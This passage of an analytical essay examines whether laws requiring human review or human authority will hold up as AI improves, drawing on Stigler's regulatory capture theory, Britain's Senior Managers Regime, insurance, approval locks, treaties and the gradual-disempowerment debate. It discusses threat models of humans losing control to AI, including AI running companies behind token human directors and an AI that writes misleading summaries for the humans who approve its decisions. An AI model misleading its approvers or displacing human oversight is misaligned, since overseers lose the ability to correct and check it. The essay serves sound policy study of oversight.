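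The video is an imperfect test, because an author could read out a script that AI wrote. A reviewer who could ask questions would learn more. But the committee is right to seek evidence about the author, because it can no longer learn enough about the human from the finished work. The inspector who can't tell whether the doctor or a second AI caught the planted errors has the same problem.

AI led this committee to want more from people, while the Transportation Department wanted to save people's time, probably because they wanted humans for different reasons. The department needs a rule, and a drafter is a means of getting one. The committee runs a conference where people learn from one another, and a correct proof serves that purpose only partly if none of the attendees understands it. An enforcer that wants a human in order to catch mistakes will lose interest in having one when AI catches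 them better, but an enforcer that wants a human to understand the decision, or to answer for it, can use a great deal of AI and still want a human.

Many laws that require human review have two purposes, and legislators rarely make clear which matters more. A patient's family may want a doctor to review an insurer's refusal to cover treatment because the software could be wrong, and also because they think a person should have to look at the case before the insurer refuses. If the software becomes very accurate, the insurer will argue that the law has lost its purpose. Whether that is true depends on whether enough legislators ever cared about the second reason.

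### Fewer humans, or none?

All of these enforcers still want people in some roles. Kazakhstan's government kept seven human directors beside SKAI on Samruk-Kazyna's board, Medicare kept clinicians for refusals, and STOC added a task that only a person may do. The Transportation Department still needs officials to approve its rules. For now, AI seems mostly to reduce the number of people an enforcer needs. But these are a few early cases, all from a year in which AI was improving quickly.

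Enforcement can still weaken when an agency needs fewer people, because Hurwicz's chain ends with people who believe in the rule, and a smaller agency has fewer of them. Suppose an agency secretly stops enforcing a human-review law, and each employee who knows has a 1% chance of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is over 99% with 500 such employees and about 18% with 20. In practice colleagues influence each other, which would change these figures, but a leak would still be less likely with fewer employees. ProPublica could expose Cigna partly because former employees talked.

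AI could make up for some of this by keeping better records or reporting breaches itself. But whoever controls the agency chooses the software's instructions and who sees its reports. An official who wants to stop enforcing a law has to persuade or frighten 500 employees, but might only have to change a setting to stop the software from reporting breaches.

### Can everything fail together?

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures could each stop needing people, and that a shift in one could worsen the shift in the others. In their account, companies that replace workers with AI gain money and political influence. A state that can tax those companies depends less on taxes from wages, so it has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which could make them more comfortable with machines in charge. Normally these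 systems can correct one another, as when voters punish a government that serves only business, or a government regulates business. If all three have stopped depending on people, there may be nothing left to correct them.

They also warn that using one system to hold back another shifts the burden to the first and can corrupt it. A human-review law, for example, protects people in the economy by putting more pressure on the state. In the payoff model, once better AI has raised the cost of real human authority to 30, an insurer that obeys the law loses 28 a year. It would then be worth paying up to that much to get rid of the law, through lobbying, campaign donations or jobs for former regulators.

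*A brief history of the automated corporation* (2024), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, is a fictional history written as if from the future. Companies automate one function after another until AI runs them, while their boards remain human in name. Regulators automate too. Because it is fiction, it can show what such a world might be like but gives no evidence that we will get there. In such a world, the regulator's software could correctly report that every company in the country had the human director the law required, even though AI ran the companies.

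The scenario is plausible partly because it doesn't require anyone to want humans gone. Suppose companies go from making a thousand decisions a day to making a million. A regulator with human inspectors can't keep up, so it buys software. Each purchase is sensible, because enforcement would be worse without it. By the time anyone asks whether the companies' human directors still decide anything, the agency may have no inspectors who have ever questioned a director.

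However, the argument that everything fails together depends on the failures being linked, as well as on each system having a weakness, and history gives some reason to doubt that they always are linked. Railroads wanted to drop their firemen for decades, and they had money and lawyers, yet Arkansas voters twice refused to repeal the state's crew laws. Those voters didn't work for the railroads, and most would have gained little from repeal. People can also want a human judge or doctor whether or not the economy needs their own labour, and as long as elections are fair they can vote to have one. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that a state which no longer needs its citizens has less reason to keep elections fair. That may be true eventually, but it is a much larger claim than that regulators will use AI, and none of the cases above tests it.

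AI does create one link between enforcers that the railroads' opponents didn't have to worry about. Suppose an insurer's doctor, a state inspector and a judge would each miss 10% of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrongful refusal in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same AI model and miss the same cases, up to one in ten gets through. Each would still have a separate office and full legal power to disagree, but the patient would lose most of the benefit of having three people review the case.

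## Can law and self-interest be made to support each other?

Law and self-interest already support each other, though not reliably. Some organised group usually gains from a rule that requires a human, and a controller who keeps a human voluntarily often does so because a court or a bank will look for one. If the group or the court loses interest, the human can lose their role. Legislators can also link the two deliberately, by making the company or the human lose something when the human has no real authority. This has worked best where somebody outside the company has their own reason to check whether the human's authority is real.

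### Somebody wants the mandate

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mostly serves the industry rather than the public. Only the state can force people to obey, and a group can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes for what it sells, or fix prices. In return, it offers politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. People who each lose a little from a regulation rarely find it worth their time to learn about it, let alone fight it.

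On Stigler's theory, a mandate also serves somebody's self-interest. He mentions building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. AI saves labour in reviewing files, so people who do that work for a living may have a similar reason to support laws that require a human reviewer.

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals may use it for administration and support. *HB1806 Passes on the House Floor*, from the state's association of social workers (NASW-IL), calls the bill "an initiative of NASW-IL". *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing agency (IDFPR), says the law will protect patients from unqualified products "while also protecting the jobs" of thousands of providers.

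California's SB 947, on firing and discipline, had a bigger sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million union members, according to Senator McNerney's office. A union can waive the human review in a collective agreement, so it could trade the review for something its members want more.

Stigler's theory also suggests that human roles will be hard to protect when most of the people in them work for an employer. He compared occupations that American states licensed in 1960 with occupations they didn't. On average, about 40% of people in the licensed occupations worked for an employer, against about 89% in the unlicensed ones. Each of a dentist's patients has little reason to fight a licence requirement, but a company that employs hundreds of draughtsmen has good reason to fight one.

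The two AI laws fit this pattern. Illinois legislators passed the therapy bill unanimously, according to a press release from IDFPR (2025). SB 947 faced opposition from "a broad coalition of industry groups" and from local governments, which are also employers, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. Two laws are not much evidence, but reviewers inside large insurers and personnel departments seem to be in a poor position, because the employers that would save money by dropping them are rich and can organise easily.

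Stigler's evidence was thin. He tried to predict when states first licensed eleven occupations from each occupation's size and concentration in cities, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the same pattern could appear if states had licensed occupations first where the public most needed protection. They add that Congress and regulators removed many of the rules on airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, and that businesses have often failed to stop costly regulation. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, conceding that it fits trucking and licensing better than environmental rules.

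Every mandate benefits someone. A human-review law protects an occupation, but it may also protect patients from a bad refusal. Khan notes that unions don't directly propose many of these bills, though they often support them alongside professional associations and consumer groups.

### If the group behind the rule shrinks

Once AI can do the work, whether a human-review law lasts depends a lot on who gains from it. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members, each of whom pays $500 a year to an association that defends such a law. The law reserves half of the profession's work for humans, and AI takes over the other half. Membership falls to 5,000 and the association's income drops from $5 million to $2.5 million, even though every company obeys the law. Meanwhile, better AI increases what the companies would save if the law were repealed.

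The law's wording, the courts and the effort needed for repeal would all remain, and the public might still like the rule. But Stigler argued that weak preferences tend to be ignored in politics, even when a majority holds them, and a mild preference for human reviewers could lose to a few companies that care intensely. Arkansas's voters kept their train crews for years, partly because they decided the question directly in a referendum.

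A law that requires a human to do a job will probably last longer if its defenders' political strength doesn't depend on that job. For example, retired people who want a doctor to look at their insurance claims will still be able to vote when AI can do the doctor's work. The social workers' association would be wise to recruit patients as allies while it still has the money to do so.

### What self-interest borrows from the law

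Controllers who keep humans for their own reasons depend on enforcers more than they might think. One such reason is to have someone to absorb the blame. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. If courts simply make the company pay, an employee to blame may still help with press coverage but saves little in court. That employee is worth much more where liability depends on whether a particular person was careless. A reform that helped victims by making companies pay automatically would therefore also remove one reason for keeping a human.

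The human role in signing contracts depends even more on the law, and legislators have already weakened that support. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed it. Companies that still have a human sign do so mostly to satisfy a cautious counterparty or a bank's rules.

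Some reasons for keeping a human in a role don't depend on legal support. A customer who wants a human yoga teacher will want one whatever the courts decide. An engineer with a stop button is useful to the owners as long as an accident would destroy something they value, although liability to outsiders makes an accident more expensive. These roles come closest to being kept by self-interest alone, and there aren't many of them.

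### A manager with something to lose

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is meant to make human managers want the authority that the law expects them to have. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could blame a committee or say they hadn't known. Since March 2016, banks have had to name a manager for each important area and give regulators a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

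In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier running the system and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who takes an AI company's word that its model is safe could be fined for a similar failure.

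One objection to personal liability is that it makes a manager without power a scapegoat, or a "moral crumple zone". Defenders reply that a manager who might lose her career has a reason to demand power before she accepts the job. They expect her to ask for staff, access to records and the right to stop the system, which she would need to show that she took reasonable steps.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the company can offer her money instead of authority. Suppose real authority would cost the company £8 million a year, and the manager faces a 2% annual chance of a £500,000 fine. Her expected loss is £10,000 a year. The company could keep the authority for its AI, add £100,000 to the salary, and probably still find a qualified candidate. British rules forbid financial firms to pay an employee's regulatory fine, but they can't easily stop firms from paying the employee more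 in advance. The islanders of Sark accepted the legal duties of thousands of directorships for modest fees, presumably because few expected anyone to enforce those duties.

Liability therefore works better when the penalty is one that a salary can't make up for, such as a lifetime ban or prison, and when regulators treat taking a powerless job as a failure in itself. The candidate must also be able to afford to turn the job down. A bank's chief risk officer usually can, but a nurse on a night shift can't, so the threat of liability would frighten the nurse without giving them any more power. That is a good reason to shield junior workers from liability, as the vetoed California bill AB 2575 would have done, while increasing it for the executives who bought the software.

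Regulators have punished few managers under the British regime. Parliament originally required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this stricter rule in 2016, before it took effect. In July 2025 the government began consulting on how to make the regime less burdensome for firms. Both steps are consistent with Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates.

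### An insurer who checks afterwards

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay for accidents only if a human had real authority over the decision. The insured company then has a financial reason to give a human that authority, even if the regulator never visits. If 1% of the insurer's 1,000 customers have an accident each year, it can investigate those ten thoroughly instead of inspecting every customer.

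The payoff model shows when this would work. Without legal enforcement, real authority was worth −8 a year to the company and a token role 0.5. If there is a 1% annual chance of an accident costing 2,000, and the insurer detects a token role in 80% of its investigations and refuses to pay, the token role costs the company an extra 16 a year on average. Real authority is then the better choice. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing 500, it can ignore the rest of the loss, so the extra cost is only 4 and the token role is still better for the company.

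| Company | Real authority | Token role | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full 2,000 | −8 | −15.5 | Real authority |
| Goes bankrupt after losing 500 | −8 | −3.5 | Token role |

Small companies with dangerous software are therefore the least likely to respond, and their victims may get nothing. A legislature could make insurers pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the company, but they couldn't recover it from a bankrupt one.

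There's little direct evidence about such policies for AI, but other kinds of insurance offer precedents. Aircraft insurance commonly sets minimum qualifications for the pilot. In a 2022 cyber insurance dispute, the insurer Travelers challenged a customer's account of its security after an attack. International Control Services, an American manufacturer, had told Travelers that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that the company had used it only for its firewall and asked a court to cancel the policy. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

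Insurers want fewer losses, though, and have no interest in preserving human authority for its own sake. If doctors who overrule a diagnostic system mostly make its answers worse, a hospital's insurer would eventually want a clause that stops them from overruling it. Relying on insurers could then work against the law it was supposed to support.

### A lock that needs a person

A company can design its systems so that an action can't happen without human approval. For example, an AI system might prepare a bank transfer that the bank's computers will execute only after a named person signs it with a key stored on a separate device. In the payoff model, this removes the controller's option of an empty seat, however little the regulator does.

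A signature doesn't ensure that the signer understands what they are approving. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve transfers from the wallet. The hackers had tampered with the signing interface, so all the required signers saw an ordinary transfer while approving one that gave the hackers control of the wallet. An AI system that prepares a decision and also writes the summary for the human approver could mislead them in a similar way, even by accident.

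It also matters who controls the lock. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates the ordinary risk that people who find a lock inconvenient will look for a way to leave it open. A company that owns the lock can give the key to its most compliant employee, or to a piece of software. This would be much harder if the bank issued the key and checked that a person held it.

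Locks suit rare and important actions, such as selling a subsidiary or giving an AI system access to a power station. Someone who has to unlock 400 insurance refusals a day would soon be in the same position as Cigna's doctors.

### Constitutions and treaties

A legislature can protect a human role from later legislatures by putting it in the constitution. Germany's constitution once required the federal administration itself to run air traffic control. In January 1991, President Richard von Weizsäcker refused to sign a law that would have handed the work to a company, because he considered it unconstitutional. Parliament amended the constitution in 1992 with the required two-thirds majorities, and a state-owned company took over in January 1993. The constitutional requirement delayed the change by about two years. It might have blocked the change if the parties had disagreed, so this protection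 is weakest when nearly everyone in parliament trusts the alternative.

A constitution can also give people the right to have a human decide their case, so that those affected have a reason to enforce it. The US Constitution does this for people accused of serious crimes, who can insist on a jury. Yet in the 2018 fiscal year, about 90% of federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty and only about 2% went to trial. Prosecutors can offer a lighter sentence to defendants who give up the right, and most accept. A state could similarly discourage people from using a constitutional right to a human judge by offering them a choice between an AI verdict tomorrow and a human one in three years.

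Treaties deal with a different weakness, companies' ability to move to countries with laxer rules. Shipping has the most useful precedent. Shipowners can register a ship almost anywhere, but international conventions set standards for crews, and port inspectors can detain a foreign ship whose crew doesn't meet them. Because a detained ship earns nothing, even an owner who registers in a lax country has a reason to hire qualified people.

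The standard can still change for everyone at once. In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be on board. That would preserve one of the world's oldest roles, but if the ship steers itself well, a master working ashore could easily become one in name only.

An agreement is much weaker without something like a port inspection to check compliance. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have an obvious interest in this, but neither can easily see how the other's command system works. If one suspected that the other had automated part of its response, its own interest in keeping a slower human in the process would weaken quickly.

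### Could AI representatives replace human offices?

Some participants in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment paper think all this effort is misdirected. They argue that owners and voters already have legal control over companies and governments, and could use it well if each had a capable, loyal AI system. It would then matter much less whether a human sat on the board.

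Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, makes the fullest case, though he wrote the post in about an hour and a half and calls its proposals quick guesses. He proposes AI representatives that would advise people, invest their savings, and pursue their interests directly when asked. They would also warn shareholders who were losing control of a company, or voters who were losing control of a democracy. To make such systems loyal to users, Greenblatt wants AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models and compete to offer the version that serves users best.

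The argument relies on ordinary selfishness more than on public spirit. Shareholders, directors and politicians like having power, so they would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would reduce their power, and vote against it if so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that handing decisions to an AI that shares people's aims could increase their effective control, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. For example, a shareholder might well get more of what she wants from a loyal AI than from a board of human directors.

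Shareholder voting would be a good place to try this. Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot scheme, only 2% of those eligible took part. The paper proposes that an AI model learn each investor's views and estimate how likely they would be to support a proposal. The fund would then add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investor's stake.

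Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 90%, 20% and 40%. The weighted total is 59%, so a fund that follows the majority votes yes. If the fund first rounds each estimate to yes or no, the result is a tie. A technical choice that no investor would notice could therefore decide the vote, so somebody has to be answerable for it.

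Fulay and colleagues suggest that the model could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. They also warn that the model may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that investors who delegate everything may lose the ability to judge the issues. An investor could end up holding her vote in name only, while her AI casts it according to the opinions it predicts she would have if she knew more.

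Representatives may also fail to work together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where people shared something limited, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Letting the agents communicate narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial. These were small practical tasks, and voters or shareholders have different problems. Still, a million loyal agents could each protect their own user and collectively lose to one large company, whose agents all pursue the same goal and may run on better models.

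Commenters on Greenblatt's post raise the harder problem of what a representative would bargain with if its worker had no savings and no employable skills. Greenblatt answers that people should get these systems early, while they still have power to use. The advice is reasonable, but it makes timing crucial, and the richest users will probably get the best representatives first.

The best objection to the hopeful view is that a representative can only use rights that others respect. A shareholder's AI may work out that the board no longer controls the company and advise her to vote the directors out. Her vote matters only if the company counts it, a court would intervene if the company didn't, and someone would enforce the court's order. If AI systems do all three jobs, she needs some assurance that they will act against whoever controls them. A few humans with real authority in those jobs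 could provide that assurance, and her AI could help by telling her when one of them had stopped reading what they signed.
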